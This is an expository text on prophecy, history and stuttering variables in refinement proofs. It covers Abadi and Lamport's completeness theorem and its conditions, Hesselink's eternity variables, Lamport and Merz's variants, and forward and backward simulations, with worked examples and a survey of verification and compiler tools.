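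P6 is stricter than necessary. If the original counter already has the supplementary condition that it eventually stops, adding j loses nothing, because the only behaviour that j rules out was already forbidden. P6 still forbids adding j. Abadi and Lamport considered replacing P6 with the requirement that Sᵖ have the same visible behaviours as S, but they saw little practical value in it. A proof would then have to show that every visible behaviour of S is also one of Sᵖ, which is itself a claim that one specification implements another.

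### Adding steps

Neither a record nor a guess, as defined so far, gives the ten-second clock a refinement mapping to the one-second clock, because the problem is that it takes too few steps. Abadi and Lamport solve this by relaxing P4′. Condition P4 allows Sᵖ to match one step of S with several steps of its own. The first makes the change from s to s′, and the rest change only the prophecy variable:

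(s, p) → (s′, p′₀) → (s′, p′₁) → … → (s′, p′ₙ), where p′ₙ = p′.

P2 relaxes the condition on initial states in the same way. A guess need not be available at the start if Sᵖ can reach it by steps that change only the guess. The König argument still works, but each arrow now stands for a short series of steps.

For the ten-second clock, let p run from 0 to 9 and let the mapping add p seconds to the time. Around the change of the minute this gives

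| Time in S₁ | p | Time in S₂ from the mapping |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:50 | 8 | 12:00:58 |
| 12:00:50 | 9 | 12:00:59 |
| 12:01:00 | 0 | 12:01:00 |
| 12:01:00 | 1 | 12:01:01 |

The displays agree throughout, and the one-second clock advances by one second at each step. P4 also holds. For example, the clock can reach 12:01:00 with p = 3 by making its own step while p is 9, which resets p to 0, and p then counts up to 3.

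Here p only counts added steps and predicts nothing. Lamport and Merz came to think it easier to count them with a separate kind of auxiliary variable, the stuttering variable. Call it s; it is normally 0. Suppose we add nine steps before each step of the ten-second clock. The first added step sets s to 9, and the next eight bring it down to 1. The clock's real step then resets s to 0. The mapping adds 10 − s seconds whenever s is positive. For the rare case in which S₁ halts and S₂ must still take internal steps, Lamport and Merz use a stuttering variable that keeps changing forever.

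### A queue whose order depends on the future

Herlihy and Wing's example is less artificial than the ten-digit one, where nothing forces S₂ to choose its digits so early. They introduced linearizability, a standard of correctness for data structures that several processes use at once. An operation such as adding an item to a queue takes time, and operations by different processes may overlap. The data structure is linearizable if each operation appears to take effect at a single instant between its start and its end.

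Surfing Complexity's *Linearizability! Refinement! Prophecy!*, a blog post about their example, describes a queue stored in an endless row of initially empty slots. To add an item, a process reserves the next free slot and then, in a separate step, writes the item there. To remove an item, a process checks the slots in order from the beginning and takes the first item it finds. If it finds none, it starts again.

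Suppose process 1 is adding A and has reserved slot 0 but written nothing. Process 2 has since reserved slot 1, written B there and finished. Process 3 has begun to remove an item and is about to look in slot 0. If process 1 acts next, it writes A, and process 3 finds A. If process 3 acts next, it finds slot 0 empty, moves on to slot 1 and takes B.

The specification's internal state is an ordinary queue, with items joining at the back and leaving from the front. The mapping must assign contents to this queue. B must be in it, because process 2 has finished. The removal cannot have taken effect yet, because that would settle which item process 3 gets, and both are still possible. This leaves three candidates for the queue's contents.

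- ⟨B⟩ fails if process 1 acts next. A would join behind B, but process 3 takes A first.
- ⟨A, B⟩ fails if process 3 looks in both slots before process 1 writes, because it takes B while A is at the front.
- ⟨B, A⟩ fails if process 1 acts next, because process 3 takes A while B is at the front.

A history variable does not help, since both futures begin from the same past and the implementation has not yet fixed the order. If process 1 had written A before process 2 reserved its slot, A would have to leave first, but items whose additions overlap may leave in either order.

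Herlihy and Wing mapped each state to the set of all queues it might represent, here the three candidates above. Backward simulations also relate one state to several. With a prophecy variable, the mapping can remain a function that takes each state to a single queue. The variable lists, in order, the values that processes will remove. Each addition to the queue appends a prediction, which can be any value, and a process may remove an item only if that item matches the first prediction. If the list begins with A, the mapping can put A ahead of B.

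Most of the guessed lists will be wrong. In the post's example, a queue receives A, B and C when the predictions are Q, W and E. No process can then remove anything, but additions continue. The mapping must still produce a legal queue, so it uses the order in which the additions finish instead. The mapping comes from Lamport's 2025 book, which works it out in full.

Accounts differ slightly on how this example led to prophecy variables. Abadi and Lamport say it was the first such example they saw, and credit Jim Saxe with the suggestion behind prophecy variables. Lamport's later note on their paper begins with Saxe, who found a simple example and devised a more complicated kind of refinement mapping to handle it. Lamport realized that a new variable would make this more complicated mapping unnecessary, and "then remembered" the Herlihy and Wing queue. The two accounts are compatible if Lamport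 had read about the queue earlier but saw its importance only after Saxe's example.

### Predicting the next action

Lamport and Merz write that they were never able to define a prophecy variable of the original kind for a realistic system. To prove P4′, one must work out the earlier guess from a later state and a later guess, and people find it hard to reason backward about a program. In 2015 Abadi published techniques for making this easier, but Lamport and Merz found those hard to understand too.

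Their own prophecy variable predicts which of several actions will happen next. An action is a kind of step, such as an input step or an output step. Suppose a specification has an action Aᵢ for each i in some set P. The prophecy variable p then follows these rules.

- At the start, p may be any element of P.
- An Aᵢ step can happen only if p = i, and afterwards p may be any element of P.
- Every other step leaves p unchanged.

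They demonstrate this with system C, a variant of the averaging system. Only *out* is visible in C, and C may undo an input by setting *in* back to rdy without producing an output. An observer who sees only *out* cannot distinguish C from system A with *in* hidden. But suppose C has just received a 7. If the mapping sends this state to one where A has also received the 7, it fails when C undoes the input, because A cannot discard a number. If the mapping sends it to one where A is still waiting for the number, it fails when C produces an output, because A would have to receive the number and produce the output in one step.

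The prophecy variable p therefore predicts which will come next, an output (do) or an undo. The mapping sets A's *in* to rdy if p = undo and to C's *in* otherwise, and leaves the count and total unchanged, so A never receives an input that C will later undo. Lamport and Merz point out in their 2020 preprint that a stuttering variable would also work here. It could add a step just before each output, which the mapping could treat as A receiving the input. This is possible only because nobody can see when inputs arrive, which is unrealistic.

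Adding p loses no behaviour, because for any behaviour of C we can set p at each moment to whichever of the two actions comes next, or to either value if neither ever comes. The rules permit all these choices. This argument does not use König's lemma, and it also works if P is infinite. P6 was needed because P4′ guarantees correct guesses only for finite stretches of a behaviour. Under the new rules, every behaviour has a correct series of predictions, even if it never ends. The unlimited counter had no such series for a run that never stops, because no natural number equals the number of counts left.

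The rules also permit predictions that cannot come true. Lamport and Merz take a system that can only add 1 to x and give it a variable that may predict an impossible action, in which case the system halts. This does no harm if the original system may halt as well. If a supplementary condition requires x to keep growing, it excludes the halted run, and every behaviour that the original allows still has a run with correct predictions. Nobody has to build the resulting specification, which they call "weird" because it lets a system start in a way that it cannot properly continue.

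A single variable can also hold many predictions. Suppose C keeps its unprocessed inputs in a queue, and the variable predicts *do* or *undo* for each one. If the inputs are ⟨3, 2, 1, 4, 7⟩ and the predictions are ⟨do, undo, undo, do, undo⟩, the mapping gives A's queue as ⟨3, 4⟩. The predictions can also form a set or any other data structure.

### A snapshot of changing memory

Lamport and Merz test the method on a simplified version of an algorithm by Yehuda Afek and colleagues. Several writers each have a register. A reader must return the values that all the registers held at one instant during the read, but it can look at only one register at a time. It reads through them repeatedly until two successive passes agree. Each write carries a number, so the reader can detect a new write even if the value is the same.

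In this example, two registers both contain *old*. The reader completes one pass, begins a second and finds *old* in register 1. Writer 1 then writes *new* to register 1 and finishes. The execution can continue in two ways.

If the reader next finds *old* in register 2, the passes agree and it returns (*old*, *old*), so the instant of the read must have come before writer 1's write. If writer 2 writes *new* in register 2 before the reader reads it, the passes disagree. The third and fourth passes then both find *new* in both registers, so the reader returns (*new*, *new*), and the instant of the read must come after both writes. The mapping must decide whether to place the read before writer 1's write by the time that write finishes, but the correct choice depends on whether writer 2 writes before the reader reads register 2.

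Lamport and Merz split the proof into two parts. They write an intermediate specification that lists every state of the memory since the read began and lets the reader return any entry in the list. A history variable is enough to show that the algorithm implements this specification. They then add a prophecy variable that predicts which entry the reader will return, and a stuttering variable that supplies the step in which the read takes effect. The added step comes just after the read begins if the prediction is 1, and just after the third write if it is 4. The prediction can be any positive integer, so P6 would have excluded it.

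They recommend the same approach for Herlihy and Wing's queue, with an intermediate specification that records only which items must leave before which others. The prophecy variable then needs to work only for this simpler specification, so the details of the slots no longer matter. They suggest that the intermediate specification is also useful in its own right. An implementer can see from it that a complete order is unnecessary, while users may still prefer to think of an ordinary queue.

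Lamport and Merz use a constant for predictions about a whole behaviour. The counter that must eventually stop is again an example, and S₂ is now a counter whose internal variable y starts at any natural number and falls by 1 with each count. Every run of the first counter has some number n that its display x never exceeds. For each n, setting y = n − x gives a refinement mapping for the runs that stay at or below n, and together these mappings cover every run. Lamport and Merz call n a prophecy constant, and they regard Hesselink's eternity variables as essentially a special case. P6 is again unnecessary, but the prover must first show that every run has such an n. This is false for a counter that may run for ever, so the mistaken proof we saw earlier fails at this first step.

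### Prophecy in current tools

Many current verification tools work directly on program code, and their prophecy variables usually predict the value that an expression will have later. One such tool is Iris, a logic for proving properties of concurrent programs. *ReLoC Reloaded* (2020) explains that the proof can use the predicted value but the program cannot. The prover adds one command that creates a list of predicted values and another that ties the next value on the list to what happens. *Verifying Lock-free Search Structure Templates* (2024) uses these commands to predict whether a decisive operation on a shared data structure will succeed. It relies on a theorem that erasing the commands leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. Abadi and Lamport's conditions P1 to P6 provide the same guarantee for their prophecy variables.

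*Stephen* (2026) introduces the idea with a "lazy coin", which resembles the ten-digit example with a single digit. The specification fixes each coin's side when the coin is created, but the program flips it only later. The proof creates a prophecy variable along with the coin and uses the predicted flip as the coin's side. *Stephen* also verifies coordination systems that recover from crashes, but this conventional design was insufficient for them and had to be extended. The prediction is much larger in *Completeness of Logical Atomicity for Linearizability in Concurrent Separation Logic* (2026), where the variable predicts every future call and return on a data structure when the structure is created.

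Other researchers have tried to find prophecy variables automatically for model checkers, which are programs that check whether a system can ever violate a given property. Large or unbounded arrays are difficult for these programs because the proof often needs a statement about every cell. If a prophecy variable predicts which cell the system will eventually read, a statement about that cell may be enough. *Counterexample-Guided Prophecy for Model Checking Modulo the Theory of Arrays* (2021) automates this replacement and reduces the problem to one without arrays or statements about all cells.

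Constructing prophecy variables automatically has been less successful elsewhere. *Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification* (2022) concerns properties that compare several runs of a system, such as that changing a secret input never changes the public output. Its tool generates prophecies by a fixed procedure and can handle only very small systems. Since a proof often needs only a few prophecies, the paper suggests adding them one at a time when proof attempts fail.

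Compilers also need information about the future. A variable is live at a point in a program if the program may still use its current value. The compiler can delete a command that computes a value nothing will use. Compilers normally find live variables by working backwards from the end of the program. Rinard and Gadient (2020), in *Dataflow Analysis With Prophecy and History Variables*, treated the set of live variables as a prediction, so that proofs about it could run forwards.

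Rinard (2026), in *Program Analysis with Prophecy and History Variables in the Nexis Compiler*, builds this into a working compiler. For the command x := y + z, if x is predicted to be live afterward, a check requires the prediction before the command to include y and z. A prediction that omitted y would fail this check, and the run would be stuck. Nexis therefore comes with proofs of "progress", meaning that every step of the original program is still possible with the predictions added, and "preservation", meaning that the predictions add no new steps. Progress rules out the kind of error that j introduced into the unlimited counter. Nexis computes its predictions with the usual backward analysis, but the proofs about its optimizations depend only on the checks and would hold however the predictions were obtained. *Prophecy Variables, Program Analysis, Binding Times, and Staged Compilation*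 (2026) obtains them by running the program again.

One Nexis optimization moves a computation closer to the place that uses its result. If a program computes x before splitting into two branches and only one branch uses x, the computation can move into that branch and disappear from the other. A prophecy variable supplies the live variables, and a history variable records which assignments have moved and can still move further. A second optimization, lazy code motion, uses six auxiliary variables. Rinard proves both optimizations correct and optimal in the proof-checking language Lean. These are the first machine-checked proofs of correctness or optimality for either optimization. A coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.8, wrote the whole system and its proofs under Rinard's supervision.

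## When must a refinement mapping exist?

Abadi and Lamport proved a completeness theorem for refinement mappings in 1988. Suppose S₁ implements S₂, S₁ is machine closed, and S₂ is internally continuous and has finite invisible nondeterminism. Then we can add a history variable to S₁ to get S₁ʰ, and a prophecy variable to S₁ʰ to get S₁ʰᵖ, such that there is a refinement mapping from S₁ʰᵖ to S₂. The added variables satisfy H1–H5 and P1–P6, with the versions of P2 and P4 that allow extra stuttering steps. S₁ʰᵖ therefore has exactly the same visible behaviours as S₁, and the mapping proves that S₁ implements S₂.

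### The three conditions

A specification is machine closed if every finite run of its state machine is the beginning of some behaviour that the specification allows. The supplementary condition can then rule out infinite behaviours but not finite runs. A clock that must never stop is machine closed, because it can continue from any point. Hesselink gives an example of a program that is not machine closed. It starts with k = 0, chooses any positive k, and then subtracts 2 from k at each step until k is 0 again. The supplementary condition requires k to be 0 infinitely often. The state machine can choose 3, but k then goes through 1, −1, −3 and never returns to 0, so no allowed behaviour contains this choice. Lamport and Merz think that specifications of systems should be machine closed except in rare cases, but Hesselink encourages people to break this rule when that makes a specification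 clearer.

S₂ has finite invisible nondeterminism if every finite stretch of its visible behaviour is compatible with only finitely many internal histories, ignoring stuttering. The specification that chooses ten digits in advance meets this condition because there are only finitely many lists of ten digits.

S₂ is internally continuous if it allows every infinite sequence of full states whose visible part is a visible behaviour of S₂ and whose finite prefixes each begin some behaviour of S₂. A specification with no supplementary condition is internally continuous, because a sequence whose finite prefixes are all runs of the state machine is itself a run of the state machine.

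### Building the mapping

The history variable h stores the whole run of S₁ so far. A state of S₁ʰ is a pair (s, h), where h is a finite prefix of some behaviour of S₁ and ends in s. Each step appends the new state to h.

The proof uses machine closure here. If S₁ can step from s to s′, H4 requires S₁ʰ to have a matching step, so the pair of s′ and the lengthened record must be a state of S₁ʰ. The pair is a state only if some allowed behaviour of S₁ begins with the lengthened record, which machine closure guarantees. H2 requires the same for a record that contains a single initial state.

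The prophecy variable p stores a finite run of S₂, without stuttering, that looks the same from outside as h. More precisely, p begins some behaviour of S₂, and the visible parts of p and h agree up to stuttering. At the start p contains one state. At each step, either S₁ moves and p stays the same, or p gains one state while S₁ moves or stutters. The refinement mapping returns the last state of p:

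f(s, h, p) = last(p).

Here is the result for a two-digit version of the ten-digit example in which S₁ displays 4 and then 7. Each pair below gives the display of S₂ and its hidden list.

| Display of S₁ | h | p | State of S₂ from the mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| blank | blank | (blank, 47) | (blank, 47) |
| 4 | blank, 4 | (blank, 47), (4, 47) | (4, 47) |
| 47 | blank, 4, 47 | (blank, 47), (4, 47), (47, 47) | (47, 47) |

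Although p records what S₂ has done, it is a prophecy variable because choosing a past for S₂ is a guess about the future of S₁. S₂ could have done several things that look the same so far, and some of them limit what it can do next. In the second row, p could contain any of the ten lists that begin with 4. If p contains 47, S₁ʰᵖ cannot display a 2 next, because no run of S₂ would extend p in the right way.

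P1, P3 and P5 follow from the definitions. For P4, suppose that S₁ steps from s to s′ and that p′ is a guess after the step. To get a guess from before the step, take the longest initial part of p′ that still looks the same as h. The states we cut off all have the same display as s′, so S₁ʰᵖ can put them back one at a time, the first during the step of S₁ and the others while S₁ stutters. If the step does not change the display, we don't have to cut anything off. P2 follows in the same way.

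P6 requires each state to have at least one guess, but only finitely many. There are finitely many because S₂ has finite invisible nondeterminism. There is at least one because S₁ implements S₂. The record h begins a behaviour of S₁, so S₂ has a behaviour that looks the same, and some initial part of that behaviour will serve as p.

We must still check that f is a refinement mapping. R1 holds because p and h look the same and so end with the same display. R2 holds because p starts as a single initial state of S₂. For R3, a step either leaves p unchanged, which gives a stuttering step, or adds a state to it. If it adds a state, the old and new last states of p are consecutive in a run of S₂, so S₂ permits the step between them.

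R4 is harder, because the mapping must take every infinite behaviour of S₁ʰᵖ to one that satisfies the supplementary condition of S₂. Every finite prefix of the resulting sequence is a prefix of some behaviour of S₂, because it matches a value of p. The visible part of the sequence is a visible behaviour of S₁, and therefore of S₂, because S₁ implements S₂. Since S₂ is internally continuous, these two facts imply that it allows the whole sequence, so R4 holds.

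### A state machine that permits everything

The theorem can fail if we drop any one of its conditions. As an example without machine closure, let S₂ be a counter that starts at 0 and adds 1 to its display at each step. S₁ also displays a number, but its state machine can start at any number and go from any number to any other. Only its supplementary condition restricts S₁, by allowing just the sequences that start at 0 and rise by 1 at a time. The two specifications allow the same behaviours, so S₁ implements S₂.

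The state machine of S₁ can jump from 0 to 5, although no allowed behaviour contains this jump. By H4, the jump is still possible after we add a history variable. If we then add a prophecy variable, P6 supplies a guess for the state after the jump, and P4 supplies one for the state before it. S₁ʰᵖ therefore has a step in which the display goes from 0 to 5. If there were a refinement mapping from S₁ʰᵖ to S₂, R1 and R3 would require S₂ to have such a step too, but it has none.

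Abadi and Lamport make the same argument for any S₂ that has no supplementary condition and whose visible behaviours form a safety requirement. They add auxiliary variables to the state machine without looking at the supplementary condition, which makes the variables practical. But if the state machine restricts nothing, no such variable can make it follow the steps of S₂.

### An unlimited guess

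The counters we used for prophecy constants show why the number of internal histories must be finite. S₁ must eventually stop counting, and S₂ cannot count once its hidden number y reaches 0. S₁ is machine closed because it can stop after any finite run, and S₂ is internally continuous because it has no supplementary condition. But a display of 0 is compatible with every value of y, so it has infinitely many possible internal histories.

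Suppose we had added both variables and found a refinement mapping. Take an initial state (0, h₀) of S₁ʰ. By P6, this state has only finitely many guesses, so the mapping gives y only finitely many values there. Let Y be the largest. S₁ can count to Y + 1 and stop. By H4, S₁ʰ can do this starting with the record h₀, and S₁ʰᵖ must have a matching behaviour that starts with one of the finitely many guesses. Under the mapping, y is at most Y at the start of that behaviour, so S₂ cannot count to Y + 1.

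Abadi and Lamport also have a more general reason for this condition. A state machine is supposed to specify safety requirements, but the state machine of S₂ forces the visible count to stop, which is a liveness requirement. They prove that a state machine with finite invisible nondeterminism cannot impose a liveness requirement in this way. The condition could be weakened slightly to let S₂ hide an infinite choice for a while, if the display later narrowed it to finitely many possibilities. They kept the stricter condition because the weaker one would need more powerful prophecy variables and longer proofs.

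### A hidden Boolean

For internal continuity, let S₁ be a counter with no supplementary condition, so it may stop at any number or count forever. S₂ displays the same count and has a hidden Boolean variable b that never changes. Its supplementary condition is that b is true if the counting eventually stops and false if it goes on forever. The two specifications have the same visible behaviours. S₁ is machine closed, and any finite count is compatible with only two internal histories of S₂, one for each value of b.

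S₂ is not internally continuous. It forbids the sequence that counts forever with b true, even though endless counting is a visible behaviour of S₂ and every finite prefix of the sequence begins an allowed behaviour in which the counting later stops.

Now add any history and prophecy variables to S₁ and suppose that f is a refinement mapping to S₂. The extended system must have a behaviour that counts forever. At each state along the way it could also halt, because S₁ could and because H5 and P5 let the supplementary condition ignore the added variables. If it did halt there, the mapping would have to make b true. But f depends only on the current state, so it makes b true at every state of the endless behaviour as well. The mapping therefore takes this behaviour to an endless count with b true, which violates R4. (Abadi and Lamport give a longer proof that uses P6. This one does not need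 it.)

We can repair the example by changing S₂. Abadi and Lamport show that any specification becomes internally continuous if we add to its supplementary condition every run of its state machine whose visible part the specification already allows. This adds no visible behaviours, and it preserves finite invisible nondeterminism if the state machine itself has it. In this example the value of b would no longer matter, so a mapping could make it true throughout. In general, though, writing the larger condition requires knowing exactly which visible behaviours S₂ allows.

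The theorem also applies if some subset of S₂'s behaviours meets both conditions and produces every visible behaviour of S₂. For example, if S₂ chooses an arbitrary integer at the start and never uses it, S₂ has infinitely many internal histories for each visible one. The behaviours in which the integer is 0 still produce every visible behaviour, and they may meet both conditions.

None of the three conditions is necessary in every case, since even a badly behaved specification has a refinement mapping to itself.

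### Safety requirements alone

The result is stronger for safety requirements. Abadi and Lamport prove that a state machine with finite invisible nondeterminism can specify any safety requirement on visible behaviour. The machine's internal state is the visible history so far, and it may add a new visible state only if some permitted behaviour begins with the longer history. Each visible history therefore has just one internal history. Every requirement also has a machine-closed specification. If specifications are written in these forms and S₂ contains only safety requirements, a refinement mapping always exists once the right variables are added.

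The safety part of the proof is always possible, even when S₂ has a troublesome supplementary condition. If S₁ implements S₂, S₁ is machine closed, and the state machine of S₂ has finite invisible nondeterminism, then the state machine of S₁ implements the state machine of S₂ when both are taken without their supplementary conditions.

To prove this, take any visible behaviour that the state machine of S₁ can produce. By machine closure, every finite prefix of it is also a prefix of a visible behaviour that S₁ allows. S₂ allows every visible behaviour that S₁ allows, so the state machine of S₂ can produce each prefix. Because S₂'s machine has finite invisible nondeterminism, its visible behaviours form a safety requirement, and any behaviour that violates a safety requirement does so in some finite prefix. S₂'s machine can therefore produce the whole behaviour.

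Two state machines without supplementary conditions are machine closed and internally continuous, so the completeness theorem applies to them. For the hidden Boolean, setting b to true throughout is enough. The resulting mapping shows that S₁ counts correctly, but not that S₂ could have chosen b correctly. Abadi and Lamport did not know whether they could say anything general about proving liveness requirements.

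### What the theorem is worth

The construction assumes that S₁ implements S₂, which is what the mapping is meant to prove, so anyone who already knew enough to carry it out would not need the mapping. To show that every state of S₁ʰ has at least one guess, we must know that S₂ can produce every finite visible history that S₁ can. To check R4, we must know that every infinite visible behaviour of S₁ is also a visible behaviour of S₂.

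The mapping is also not a good model for the ones people use in practice. For the alternating bit, the history variable only had to count display changes modulo 8, and the mapping copied it into the counter. The theorem's construction would instead store every state of the alternating bit in h and every state of the three-bit clock in p. Lamport and Merz say that such a result matters because it shows that a proof method has no inherent limitations, but that it does not show how to use the method. They write that imitating the completeness proof would put "a state-based veneer over a behavioral proof", when the purpose of refinement mappings is to avoid reasoning about whole behaviours. In their 2020 preprint, they add that a model checker would have to handle "impossibly complex" states.

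The theorem also allows a refinement mapping to be any function from states to states, whether or not anyone can write it down. Abadi and Lamport did not know which languages could express the variables and mappings that the theorem guarantees. They also left open whether specifications in languages that people might want to use, such as the various forms of temporal logic, meet the conditions on S₂. The conditions hold trivially in a language expressive enough to specify any requirement without internal state, but one can also invent a language so limited that no specification written in it meets them.

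They saw little practical value in replacing P6 with a direct requirement that the visible behaviours stay the same, so they only sketch the resulting theorem. In this version, the prophecy variable holds a complete infinite behaviour τ of S₂ and a position n. The position advances by 1 at each step, and the mapping returns the nth state of τ. Since τ already contains everything S₂ will do, there is no need to extend a finite run or to keep the number of guesses finite.

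This version makes finite invisible nondeterminism of S₂ unnecessary, but S₂ must still be internally continuous, although Abadi and Lamport say that neither condition is needed. The argument about the hidden Boolean did not use P6, so it still applies. If τ counts forever with b false, S₁ʰᵖ may halt after three counts, and the mapping then gives a count that stops while b is false.

### Eternity variables

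Hesselink's eternity variables build on the idea of making every choice at the start. An eternity variable m takes some value before the first step and never changes. A relation R specifies which values of m are compatible with each state, and the extended system contains only compatible pairs of states and values. The proof obligation is that, for every behaviour x₀, x₁, x₂, … of the original system, some value of m is compatible with every xᵢ.

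This makes it easy to prove that adding the variable loses no behaviour, because we can attach the value m to every state of the behaviour. The argument does not use König's lemma, so m can have infinitely many values. Hesselink wanted this for systems such as databases, where a guess might be the sequence number of a transaction. Computer storage is finite, but he considers it unacceptable for a specification to limit the number of transactions.

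One of his examples is a counter j that rises from 0 and sometimes drops back to 0, with the supplementary condition that it drops infinitely often. The higher-level specification adds a variable z, which is 0 when j is 0. When j rises to 1, z becomes the value from which j will next drop. Since z can be any positive integer, the natural prophecy variable would violate P6.

Hesselink first adds history variables that record the number of drops so far, n, and the heights from which j dropped. The eternity variable m is an infinite list of heights, and R requires its first n entries to match the recorded heights. Every behaviour has a suitable m, because j drops infinitely often and the record eventually contains every entry. The mapping sets z to 0 when j is 0, and otherwise to the entry of m that comes after the first n. If m begins 2, 1, this gives

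| j | Drops so far | z from the mapping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 |

If j rises to 3 when the next entry is 2, it can never drop again without contradicting m. The supplementary condition excludes this run because j must keep dropping. Apart from the choice of m, the proof concerns only single states and steps. Hesselink recommends this pattern, in which a history variable gradually fills in the value of an eternity variable. He used eternity variables to verify a database interface and checked the proof with the theorem prover NQTHM.

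His completeness theorem needs neither machine closure nor finite invisible nondeterminism. The proof adds a history variable that stores the run so far and an eternity variable that stores a complete behaviour of S₂. R keeps only those runs that begin an allowed behaviour of S₁ and match the stored behaviour of S₂, so it removes the jump from 0 to 5 in the example with the permissive state machine. An eternity variable may remove this jump because it has to preserve only complete behaviours that satisfy the supplementary condition, whereas H4 requires a history variable to preserve every step of the state machine.

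Hesselink replaces internal continuity with "preservation of quiescence", which requires that every behaviour of S₁ have a matching behaviour of S₂ that may halt wherever the behaviour of S₁ may halt. Internal continuity implies this weaker condition when S₁ implements S₂. The hidden Boolean does not meet it, because S₁ may halt at any point of an endless count, while the only matching behaviour of S₂ has b false and is never allowed to halt. Hesselink also proves the converse, that the combination of variables and a mapping always preserves quiescence, so he could not weaken the condition further in his setting.

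The condition is easy to overlook. Hesselink published an incorrect completeness theorem without it in 2002, and noticed the error when the proceedings were already in print. The corrected theorem covers only implementations that take at least as many steps as their specifications. It therefore doesn't cover the ten-second clock, and Hesselink developed a separate theory for such cases.

### Predicting the whole run

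Lamport and Merz sketch a proof that needs none of the three conditions and no assumption about quiescence. They adapt Hesselink's argument to prophecy constants and add stuttering variables. They assume only that the specification language is expressive enough, which they say is true of Lamport's TLA⁺.

The construction requires an S₁ that never halts. If S₁ might halt, adding a stuttering variable that keeps changing forever makes it continue to take steps after its other variables have stopped changing. A history variable h starts at 1 and counts the steps. The prophecy constant σ is a complete behaviour of S₁, and the current state must always equal the state at position h in σ. This condition rules out no behaviour of S₁, because σ can be chosen to be that behaviour.

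Since S₁ implements S₂, each behaviour σ of S₁ has a matching behaviour τ of S₂. The mapping takes the current position in σ to the corresponding position in τ. If τ has more steps than σ between two changes of the display, another stuttering variable adds the extra steps to S₁.

In the hidden Boolean example, σ shows whether the counting will stop, and the mapping can set b accordingly. A run that stopped counting when σ predicted an endless count would contradict σ, so the argument about halting no longer applies. Lamport and Merz point out that a much smaller prediction, a constant indicating whether the behaviour terminates, is enough here.

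They also sketch a version with a prophecy variable. A history variable stores the states of S₁ so far, and the prophecy variable predicts the remaining states as an infinite sequence. Together the two variables make up σ, and each step moves one state from the prophecy variable to the history variable. If a prediction is wrong, the extended system halts, and the supplementary condition excludes the run.

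Lamport and Merz suggest using prophecy variables for safety requirements and prophecy constants for liveness requirements. Variables work well for predicting which of several things will be allowed to happen next, and constants for predicting what will eventually happen.

### Existence without auxiliary variables

A stricter definition of implementation makes the existence of a mapping much easier to prove. In *A Compositional Theory of Refinement for Branching Time*, Manolios compares the trees of possible futures that begin at each state, instead of single behaviours. One system refines another if we can map each of its states to a higher-level state whose possible futures include a match for each of the original state's. Manolios proves that such a map always exists when one system refines another in this sense, without auxiliary variables or any of Abadi and Lamport's conditions.

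This does not contradict the earlier examples, because some correct implementations do not count as refinements under the stricter definition. In the ten-digit example, no single list can match all the futures open to the lower-level system at the start. Manolios needs only variables like prophecy variables to return to the ordinary definition. These variables remove the branching by fixing the future in advance.

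Manolios also allows the map to determine what counts as visible, and warns that a complicated map can then bypass the verification problem. For example, if one system counts through the natural numbers and another lists the primes, the map that takes i to the ith prime shows that the first system refines the second, although nobody would accept a counter as a program for finding primes. Under Abadi and Lamport's definition, R1 rules this out if both systems display their numbers, because the mapping must preserve the display. Manolios advises using simple maps with a clear relationship between each state and its image, but does not make this a formal requirement. A specification might use decimal numbers where the implementation uses binary or spreads one number over several registers, and it is hard to say in advance which relationships are reasonable.

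## How do forward and backward simulations restate the result?

Abadi and Lamport add variables to an implementation until a function from its states to the specification's states is enough to prove it correct. Simulations leave the implementation unchanged and replace the function with a relation, which can pair one lower-level state with several higher-level ones. Lynch and Vaandrager show that a forward simulation can prove exactly what a history variable and a refinement mapping can prove together, and that the same holds for a backward simulation when a prophecy variable replaces the history variable. The completeness theorem then follows in a few lines.

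### Automata and traces

Lynch and Vaandrager describe a system as an automaton with a set of states, at least one start state, and a set of steps. Each step goes from one state to another and is labelled with an action. Every action is visible except one, the internal action τ. A run begins in a start state and follows a finite or infinite sequence of steps. Its trace is the sequence of its visible actions.

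An observer sees the actions but not the states, so traces replace visible behaviours. A lower-level automaton A implements a higher-level automaton B if every trace of A is also a trace of B. (These automata are unrelated to the averaging systems A and B.)

These automata have no supplementary condition, so machine closure and internal continuity hold trivially. The only remaining condition is finite invisible nondeterminism, which B has if it has finitely many start states and, from any state, any finite sequence of visible actions leads to only finitely many states.

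We write s –a→ t for a step of A from s to t with action a. B can get from u to v by a if some series of B's steps leads from u to v and contains exactly one visible action, a. If a is τ, the series must contain no visible action, and it may be empty.

A refinement from A to B is a function r that takes start states to start states and ensures that, for every step s –a→ t of A, B can get from r(s) to r(t) by a. This is a refinement mapping with actions in place of displays. Stuttering variables are unnecessary because B may use several steps to match one step of A.

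A forward simulation is a relation between the states of A and the states of B that satisfies two conditions.

- FS1. Every start state of A is related to at least one start state of B.
- FS2. If A has the step s –a→ t and s is related to u, then B can get from u by a to some state related to t.

A backward simulation satisfies three.

- BS1. Every state of A is related to at least one state of B.
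- BS2. A start state of A is related only to start states of B.
- BS3. If A has the step s –a→ t and t is related to v, then B can get to v by a from some state related to s.

FS2 requires a higher-level state after the step, given one before it. BS3 requires a higher-level state before the step, given one after it, just as P4′ requires an earlier guess.

### A choice made late and a choice made early

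Suppose A does *a* and then either *b* or *c*. B has the same traces, but its *a* step determines whether *b* or *c* follows.

| Automaton | Steps |
|---|---|
| A | 0 –a→ 1, 1 –b→ 2, 1 –c→ 3 |
| B | 0′ –a→ p, 0′ –a→ q, p –b→ 2′, q –c→ 3′ |

Each automaton has four traces: the empty one, a, ab and ac. A refinement from B to A maps both p and q to 1, which proves that B implements A. Proving that A implements B is harder.

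There is no forward simulation from A to B. FS1 would require a forward simulation to relate 0 to 0′, the only start state of B. When A does a, FS2 would then require 1 to be related to p or q. If 1 is related to p, FS2 fails when A does c, because B can do only b from p. If 1 is related to q, FS2 fails when A does b. Relating 1 to both states does not help, because FS2 must hold for every related pair.

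The following relation is a backward simulation.

| State of A | Related states of B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0′ |
| 1 | p and q |
| 2 | 2′ |
| 3 | 3′ |

The table shows that BS1 and BS2 hold. BS3 requires four checks. When A goes from 1 to 2 by b, B must be able to reach 2′ by b from p or q, and it can do so from p. When A goes from 1 to 3 by c, B can reach 3′ by c from q. When A goes from 0 to 1 by a, BS3 must hold for both p and q, and B can reach either by a from 0′. It doesn't matter here that p permits only b, because BS3 places no condition on what B can do next.

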